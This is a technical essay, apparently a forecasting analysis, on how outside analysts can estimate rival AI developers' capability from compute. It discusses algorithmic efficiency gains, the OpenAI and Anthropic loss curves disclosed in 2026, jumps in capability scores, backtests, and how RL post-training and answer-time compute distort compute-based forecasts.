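Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together they make 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

The essay uses the same distinction to question Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. His definition included running models more efficiently on the hardware. If Anthropic uses more of its chips' potential, it can perform more operations for the same money, but each operation adds no more capability than before. An analyst who measures compute in FLOP would count that gain twice by adding it to both the compute estimate and the offset.

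Patel and Han's ratio of data gains to design gains may not hold for frontier models. Careful selection of training text helps a small model a lot because it has little room for what it learns, but a large model has capacity to spare and may learn more from a huge, rough collection. Filtering too strictly can even hurt a large model, because the developer then has to repeat the remaining text many times. Patel and Han also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit.

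Frontier developers also have data that no public collection includes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. This private data could explain part of the difference between a rate of improvement below twofold for small public models and six- to tenfold at the frontier. Methods that save more compute in larger runs may explain another part.

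### Methods that help more in larger runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which took larger runs.

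They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to the balance between parameters and training tokens reduced it by a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes by a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, whereas at 10¹⁶ FLOP it might be only 20-fold. The two changes whose benefits grew with compute, the Transformer and the rebalancing, account for 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

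The paper extrapolates far beyond its experiment, in which the largest Transformers had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version for extending its results by about five orders of magnitude. Both changes are also old. Developers already use Transformers, so the field's current slope includes that benefit. The slope hardly changed when Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later improvements to the Transformer together. Their work shows that a new method can steepen a developer's curve, but not that recent methods have done so.

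Records of released models don't settle the question either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and those versions predicted new data about as well as the one they chose. Ho and colleagues wanted to test the idea on recent models but had too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters on each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the gain f rises steadily between those points on a logarithmic scale, then

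log₁₀ f = 0.041 + 0.112 × (log₁₀ C − 20)

A model trained with C operations now performs like an old-style model trained with f × C, so its score is

S = A + β(log₁₀ C + log₁₀ f)

where A and β are the old line's intercept and slope. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.112β points instead of β. On Developer R's scale, the slope rises from 15 to 16.7, and the benefit of the new method depends on the size of the run.

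| Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1-fold | 0.6 |
| 10²³ | 2.4-fold | 5.7 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.0-fold | 9.0 |

If the developer's only release using the new method is a 10²⁰ FLOP model, an analyst who measures the gain on that model would raise the whole line by 0.6 points, and the forecast for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would be 8.4 points too low. With a release at 10²³ FLOP, the error would fall to about 3 points. The analyst would be unlikely to notice the steeper slope, because it rises by only 1.7 points, and the standard error of Developer R's slope was 4.2 even with three models spread over a hundredfold range of compute.

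A developer can measure this effect directly. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the 3.3-fold gain came from using the new methods in a larger run.

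Davidson guesses that companies calculate their yearly gains the first way, without the smaller model, and that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from this. An outsider can't order the extra training run, so the closest substitute is a smaller model from the same generation, provided the developer didn't distil it from the larger one.

The error is small if the analyst has a recent calibration point close to the size of the new run. With the mixture-of-experts numbers, a threefold increase in compute adds only 0.8 points more than the old slope predicts. Steepening every rival's line as a precaution would also be a mistake, because Mertens and colleagues found a flatter slope among larger models, which lowers forecasts.

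Testing a rival's published method in a small experiment has the same weakness as calibrating on a small release. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest of the past advances the team reviewed had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An outsider with a modest cluster could try such a method, see almost no benefit and wrongly conclude that the rival had gained little from it.

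## Does one developer's curve move steadily or in jumps?

The yearly rates of efficiency gain are averages over several years and many developers. A developer that improves sixfold a year on average may make no progress for two years and then catch up in a single release. If so, an analyst who raises the developer's curve a little every month will usually be wrong. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026 allow a rare check on this, because they go back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, and public test scores go back about as far.

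### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

For the series that Pachocki published in November 2026, OpenAI tested each base model (the model as it stood after pretraining) on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the tester calculates log-perplexity by looking up the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it, then averaging the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A log-perplexity of L means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of e⁻ᴸ on average (using the geometric mean).

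| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| Unnamed later model | – | 0.76 | 47% |

The first two figures and the last come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. All the figures are approximate. Pachocki links the 0.76 model to groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches 50%.

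OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra was very large.

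Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two connected straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The 7.1 depends a good deal on GPT-3.5. The slower line falls by 0.07 to 0.09 in total between 2022 and February 2026, about the same as the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only 0.008 in two years, or 0.004 a year, about a fortieth of the later rate. So OpenAI's history looks more like a drop, a long flat stretch with one outlier, and another drop than like a slow slope followed by a fast one.

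Two connected lines cannot represent a sudden drop, so the fit turns any drop into a steep slope. A forecast that extends this slope would predict continued rapid decline even if the drop happened only once. At 0.156 a year, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months. If the pace went back to 0.022 a year, that would take nearly three years.

### What caused the break?

OpenAI gave dates and losses but no compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and an outside analyst needs that version even more. Near any one level, loss depends roughly on effective compute:

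loss = a − b × (log₁₀ C + log₁₀ E)

C is training compute, E is the efficiency factor, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.06, an invented value, a fall of 0.12 in loss means that effective compute grew a hundredfold. OpenAI could have trained with a hundred times the compute at constant efficiency, with ten times the compute at ten times the efficiency, or with the same compute at a hundred times the efficiency. All three would produce the same losses, but efficiency gains alone would raise the developer's line by 30 points, at a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, while larger runs alone would leave the line unchanged.

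Outside evidence about the size of the runs is mixed. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. If so, the company had built up far more hardware than its last successful run had needed. OpenAI had also shown with GPT-4.5, a year before the break, that it could reach a lower loss with a bigger model. But Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some runs of under 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a different company, however, and its disclosure concerns capability, not loss.

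Part of the evidence for better methods is a comment by OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to gw, he described the model Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the February break. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months, and outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four. This leaves time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research, and then scale up once or twice on hardware it already had. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out, but does not claim it is definitely true.

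On this account, there may have been no lasting acceleration. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 0.76 model, the loss fell by 0.23, or roughly 0.05 a year. If a company's research improved steadily at that rate, but it could not put the results into a finished model from 2023 to 2025, its curve would have about the same start, plateau and finish.

Another possibility is that AI systems now speed up the research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reviews figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 about its own staff. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen along a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. The surge in use came five months after the February break, which counts against this explanation for that break, though AI assistance could have contributed to GPT-6.2.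 The levelling out of experiments is weaker evidence against a speedup, since researchers may be running better experiments or may lack the compute to run more.

The break could also be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph reflects how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the series corrects for this. The newer tokenizer generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict individually. If it used 5% fewer tokens for the test text, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's tokens, a real improvement on 0.91. The tokenizer change may therefore account for part of the plateau. But it came in May 2024, so it cannot explain a break in 2026 unless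 OpenAI changed something again.

Testing only on code creates a similar problem. A model trained on more code would improve on this test without necessarily predicting other text better, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one source of future gains. Results from open models make this problem less worrying. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared capability trends at a fixed loss, and the results hardly changed when the loss was measured on web text or miscellaneous training data instead of code.

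The best-supported explanation so far is that delayed research arrived together with larger runs, mainly because this fits the dates and relies on something OpenAI has said. We still don't know how much of the drop came from each. The next year of releases should help, because if OpenAI was using up a backlog, the pace should slow once the backlog is gone. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

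### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan answered in December 2026 with Anthropic's own curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. It falls over time, as OpenAI's does. But nobody can tell from these curves which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units.

Loss per token isn't directly comparable between developers because their tokenizers split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a loss of 1.3 per word. A model that uses 1.3 tokens per word has a loss per token of 1.0, while one that uses 1.6 has a loss per token of 0.81. A regulator comparing the two figures would think the second model was far more advanced. OpenAI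 staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Testing every company's models on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference.

oaoage reports that the slopes, at least, are comparable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says that only the shapes are, which is safer. If a tokenizer lowers every loss by a fifth, it also lowers the yearly fall by a fifth. The ratio between the rates before and after a break doesn't change, so METR's 7.1 could be set against the same ratio for Anthropic, but its 0.156 could not be set against Anthropic's yearly fall.

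Anthropic's curve has flat stretches too. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, although their capability scores rose. A commenter in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) also takes the graph as confirmation that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. 机器之心 describes a sharp drop at the end of the curve, for an internal model from November 2026.

Some of this unevenness arises because a developer often releases several models from one pretraining run. Loss can change only when the developer finishes a new run or trains the old base further, so a plot of loss against release date has steps even if the company's research advances every week. Counting each release as a separate observation overstates the evidence for the flat parts.

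### Breaks in capability

OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch in its loss. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score from any developer began improving 90% faster in April 2024. nostalgebraist observed that this near-doubling came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, each company's progress was roughly linear both before and after its rate doubled. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either rate doubled, so it was faster again once both had, and it caught up.

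Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the 2024 break more closely by testing eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. Three measures were best fit by two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no break. Epoch AI suggests that RL post-training has not focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. An analyst could find a break in a rival's curve on one measure and miss it on another.

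The cause of Anthropic's later break is more disputed. Many people attribute it to coding agents helping with AI development. nostalgebraist objects that nobody explained OpenAI's 2024 break this way, since agents were too weak then, and that the frontier has not sped up twice. If reasoning training had doubled the pace and coding agents had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before. In the data, each company's pace doubles only once, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may also be an effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than OpenAI's.

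That view fits the dates only if what arrived late was large-scale reasoning training, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend broke. Grendel1209's figures give nostalgebraist some support, because they are evidence against the alternative explanation that coding agents nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. OpenAI's models are almost as good, so coding agents should have given it a large boost too, but the number of experiments per researcher shows little sign of one.

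Model size may also have played a part. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, which has a recent trend of 29 points a year. In its assessment, METR argues against a single jump with no change in pace, but dprkay found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. A commenter on Lifland's thread says an unreleased model's score of 186.3 in late 2026 was about what Anthropic's recent pace predicted, so the faster pace seems to have lasted.

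### A backtest

An analyst can find out how much such breaks would have hurt by forecasting the past. The procedure is to fit the curve to a developer's first n generations, predict generation n + 1, and record the miss:

miss = S₍ₙ₊₁₎ − (Aₙ + βₙ × log₁₀ C₍ₙ₊₁₎)

The analyst fits Aₙ and βₙ to the first n generations only, predicts the next one, then adds it to the data, refits and repeats. If the analyst enters the new model's true compute, the prediction error comes from the curve alone. Using the estimate an outsider had at the time adds the error in the compute figure, which would also be present in a forecast of an undeclared run.

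OpenAI's compute is too uncertain for this test, but it also works with release dates in place of log₁₀ C. The table applies it to Epoch AI's scores for seven models: GPT-3.5 (118.6), GPT-4 (125.8), GPT-4o (128.3), and the four in the table. One forecast uses a line fitted to all the earlier models, and the other uses a line through the two most recent of them.

| Model forecast | Actual ECI | Forecast from all earlier models | Miss | Forecast from the latest two | Miss |
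|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.3 | 131.8 | +10.5 | 129.6 | +12.7 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 140.6 | +6.1 | 150.0 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 146.1 | +3.9 | 151.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.7 | +1.4 | 153.6 | −1.6 |

Neither method predicted the jump at o1. The long line then stayed too low for three more generations because the older models still lowered the fit. The short line caught up immediately but overshot, because the jump made its slope too steep. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 6.5 points for both.

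The results also suggest that OpenAI's scores jumped with o1 and then rose faster. They rose by about 4.4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 9.9 a year from o1 to GPT-5.2, close to the doubling that nostalgebraist describes. But o1 was already 10.5 points above the earlier trend line.

The same test gives much better results for Anthropic. When it starts with Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecasts the next five major releases, up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the long line misses by between −1.4 and +3.6 points, with a typical miss of 1.8 points. An analyst might have concluded from this that Anthropic was the predictable developer.

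Anthropic's curve later broke from its earlier trend. On the AECI, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, a gain of about 15 points a year. Extending that line to November 2026 gives about 165, and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. A line through three models could easily be off by 7 points at that distance, but this one was off by about 14. A good backtest on a period with no break is little help in predicting how large the error will be when one comes, so the analyst should pool forecast errors from several developers instead of relying on the rival's own record.

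These tests make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. They use today's scores for old models, but later results have shifted those scores from what an analyst had in 2024. Choosing which releases count as generations also involves hindsight. To address this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including one version with only record-setting models and another with all the main numbered releases. It measured errors at several distances, from the next model to a year ahead, and used six months ahead as its main test. It also dropped observations in turn to see whether a different curve would perform best.

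Epoch AI's best-performing curve, which has separate lines for reasoning and other models, would not have helped anyone in August 2024, because there were no reasoning models to fit a line to until OpenAI released the first one that September. Knowing that a break has happened improves later forecasts, but not the forecast made just before the break, which mattered most.

### Allowing for the next jump

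Since analysts can seldom predict a jump, they should allow for one in the width of the forecast. A simple model is

next score = fitted line + ordinary miss + J × B

where J is the size of a jump, and B is 1 if the next generation jumps and 0 otherwise. If jumps have probability p and ordinary misses have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² + p(1 − p)J²

OpenAI and Anthropic each show one break in capability over roughly three and a half years of releases. At two generations a year, that is about one generation in seven, a very rough figure because it rests on two events at two companies. If a jump is 10 points, as o1's was, and σ is 4 points, allowing for such jumps raises the standard deviation from 4 to 5.3.

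That number doesn't show that the risk is mostly of landing above the line. Without jumps, the 90% range extends 6.6 points either side of the line, but with them it runs from 6.3 points below to about 11.7 above. At a slope of 15, the top of the range corresponds to a model trained with 6 times the compute, instead of 2.8 times. The risk also grows while the rival releases nothing. The chance of at least one jump over three unseen generations is 37%.

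Jumps also distort estimates of compute based on capability. A model that scores 10 points above its developer's old trend line appears to have used 4.6 times its true compute.

The probability of a jump need not stay at one in seven. A developer that has spent two years buying hardware and running experiments, with little improvement in its released models, is probably more likely to jump than one that has just jumped. An agreement to limit pre-training can create the same situation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies stop training better base models but continue their research, they accumulate unused improvements. A company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could then catch up very quickly and return close to its original trend. A calibration point from just before such a pause would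 badly underestimate the first model after it.

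## How does reinforcement learning change the curve?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell, but its public capability score rose by 26 points. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A curve based on total training compute fits this progress poorly, because the same amount of compute can add far more or far less capability when spent on RL post-training than when spent on pretraining.

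### What RL compute pays for

RL post-training repeats three steps many times. First, the model generates several attempts at each task in a batch. A grader then marks the attempts, for example by checking the final answer or running the code. Finally, the developer updates the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. The update takes about six, as in pretraining. The compute for a simple RL run is therefore roughly

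C_RL ≈ 8NT

where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens in all the attempts together. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million tasks, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. That comes to 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens and 6.4 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70 times as much. The RL figure leaves out the grader, which costs almost nothing if it only compares answers but a good deal if it is another large language model.

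The model gets much less feedback per operation in the RL run than in pretraining. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token, or one for every 3 × 10¹¹ operations. In the RL run, it gets one grade per attempt, or one for every 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 13,000 times as many.

Many of those grades are also useless. One common method compares each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task where every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in 85% of cases. Making 64 attempts reduces that to 53% but takes four times as much compute. *IsoCompute Playbook: Optimally Scaling Sampling Compute for LLM RL* (2026) examines how best to use this sampling compute.

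Although RL looks like an inefficient way to learn, the first compute used for it can improve a model enormously. The usual explanation is that a pretrained model already contains much of the knowledge it needs, and RL trains it to use that knowledge by working in steps, checking results and trying another approach when one fails. If that is right, further gains should take more compute once the model has learned to do this.

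### Equal loss, different scores

Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's loss figures includes several models that had nearly equal pretraining loss but differed in capability. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
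| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to training with 29 times as much compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL. o3's loss is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, which is too small a difference to explain the gain. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scored 10 points higher, so at that rate a reduction of 0.002 would add less than a point.

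An analyst who obtained only the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would also have ranked them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. The same is roughly true of a forecast based on pretraining compute alone, since the developer can always add RL afterwards.

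These comparisons are good evidence that something other than pretraining matters a lot, but they don't isolate the effect of RL compute. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 generate a chain of thought before answering, so part of the gap comes from the compute used to answer. The choice of benchmarks may matter too, because the AECI relies largely on Anthropic's internal tests, and a larger model like GPT-4.5 might do relatively better on a test of obscure facts. But the public index shows much the same pattern, with o3 18.5 points above GPT-4o. All four OpenAI models also came out after the tokenizer change that makes GPT-4's loss hard to compare with that of later models.

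### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, but was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A line through these two models on a plot of capability against total compute would slope downwards.

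Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to how little compute developers had been using for post-training. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much for pretraining. New reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining.

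Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques could achieve the same performance as before with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one that previously needed $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but that would have required many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and many suitable training tasks, which take time to design. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, but it fits the low compute and high scores well.

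Gains that take so little extra compute can't last long. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute after that would double the total compute of the training run.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL, which suggests that its RL compute did not keep growing at that pace. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If only 1% of that was RL, another year of growth at the same pace would have brought RL alone to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of the 2026 models stayed under.

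Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, as the easy gains from post-training ran out. Outsiders can't yet check this because they lack compute figures for OpenAI's 2026 models.

### How RL gains level off

The most detailed public measurements of returns to RL compute come from Khatri, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test training recipes and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which its writers have since updated, gives the equation as

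r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here, C is RL compute alone, and r(C) is the model's average reward, such as the fraction of problems it solves. r₀ is the reward before RL begins, and A is the ceiling that reward approaches as RL compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain from r₀ to A, and B controls how sharply reward rises around that point.

For example, suppose a model solves 20% of problems before RL, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.

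| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Problems solved | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | – |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

In the middle of the range, this curve looks like the straight line for pretraining, with an equal gain for each tenfold increase in compute. An analyst who saw only the first three rows would forecast 73% for the fourth.

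Khatri and colleagues found that they could use the curve to predict the later part of a long run from the earlier part. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and a larger mixture-of-experts model for 50,000, and both runs stayed close to the extrapolated curves. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition outside the training distribution, also rose smoothly.

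The larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute and then surpassed it. Longer attempts and larger batches also raised the performance ceiling but slowed the early gains. So the capability gained from a given amount of RL compute depends on the pretrained model and the training recipe, and a recipe that looks worse in a short test may do better in a long run.

The ceiling is hard to estimate before the curve starts to bend. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the equation is approximately

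r(C) ≈ r₀ + (A − r₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

Doubling both A − r₀ and C_mid^B leaves this unchanged. In the example, a second model with a ceiling of 100% and a C_mid of 20,000 GPU-hours would also have gained about 2 points after 500 GPU-hours. After a million GPU-hours, it would solve 98% of the problems, while the first model would solve only 60%. A developer can stop a run partway and look at the trend, but an outsider usually sees only one finished model from each run.

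It is also unclear how well the S-shape describes a frontier developer's whole RL programme. At the chip speed in the EU's example, 100,000 GPU-hours is about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/500 of 10²⁶ FLOP. The ceiling also applies to only one recipe and one set of tasks, while 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trains with thousands of RL environments. A developer that keeps adding new kinds of task starts a new S-curve each time, and the sum of these curves could rise fairly steadily for years even if each one levels off.

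### A curve with two inputs

An analyst can allow for RL by splitting training compute into two variables. A simple version adds the S-shaped RL gain to the usual line for pretraining:

S = a + β log₁₀ C_pre + G / (1 + (C_mid/C_RL)^B)

C_pre is pretraining compute and C_RL is RL compute. β is the slope for pretraining, and G is the most points RL can add.

Suppose a developer's true curve has a pretraining slope of 15 and gives a score of 100 at 10²⁴ FLOP without RL. RL can add up to 25 points, C_mid is 10²⁴ FLOP and B is 1. The developer releases three generations, all with 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, and increases RL compute tenfold from each generation to the next.

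| Generation | RL compute | Total compute | Score | Value of one more RL operation, in pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²³ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 117.3 | 32 |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | 1.10 × 10²⁵ | 127.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10²⁵ | 2.00 × 10²⁵ | 137.7 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the ratio of the gain from a little more RL to the gain from the same amount of additional pretraining compute. In the first generation, one more operation of RL gives as much gain as 32 more operations of pretraining. By the third generation, it gives only a third as much gain as one more operation of pretraining, so the developer would have done better to stop RL earlier and use the remaining compute for pretraining.

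An analyst who knows only the totals would see a 20-point improvement from doubling the compute. The least-squares line through the three models has a slope of 58 points per tenfold increase in compute, almost four times the true slope for pretraining. If the analyst instead fixed the slope at 15, the developer's offset would appear to rise by 16 points, equivalent to a twelvefold gain in efficiency. But the developer has found no new method since the first generation and has only changed how much RL it does.

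Suppose the developer truthfully declares a fourth run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and 10²⁵ for RL, the model will score 152.7. If the two amounts are swapped, it will score 139.8. Extrapolating the steep line gives 181 in both cases. Using the slope of 15 and the third generation's offset gives 149, which is much closer, but total compute alone still can't distinguish two runs whose scores differ by 13 points. Declaring compute for the two stages separately would remove this problem.

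The model above assumes that RL adds as many points to a weak pretrained model as to a strong one. Results from Khatri and colleagues suggest that stronger models have higher ceilings. If so, G rises with C_pre, and extra pretraining is worth more to a developer that does a lot of RL than to one that does little. The analyst would need another parameter to describe this. The second case in the fourth-generation example, with most of the compute in RL, might then be even weaker by comparison.

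### Compute spent on answering

Training compute does not include the compute a model uses when it answers. A model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations when it thinks for 60,000 tokens, 60 times as many as when it thinks for 1,000. The extra thinking can raise its score.

Scores can keep rising with more compute for longer than testers expect. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people had expected scores to level off as models used more compute. With more data, the scores never quite leveled off. Models also often stop before they reach the limit they are given. On PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. A later model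 that kept working for longer might score higher without being any better at each step.

In a July discussion of how to measure model ability, METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of how much the tester spends. One measure of ability is the least a tester must spend for the model to reach a chosen score. If a new generation needed, say, a third as much money to reach every score, that ratio would fully describe the improvement. But METR sees some reason to think that new models improve most when the tester spends a lot. A rival's newest model might then lead by 2 points at a small budget and by 10 at a large one, so the rival's developer offset would depend on the tester's budget.

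This could also explain why OpenAI's loss and its capability scores have changed so differently. The loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026, but the ECI and METR's capability index show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports on a research note about this by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR, published on 5 December 2026. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect this improvement.

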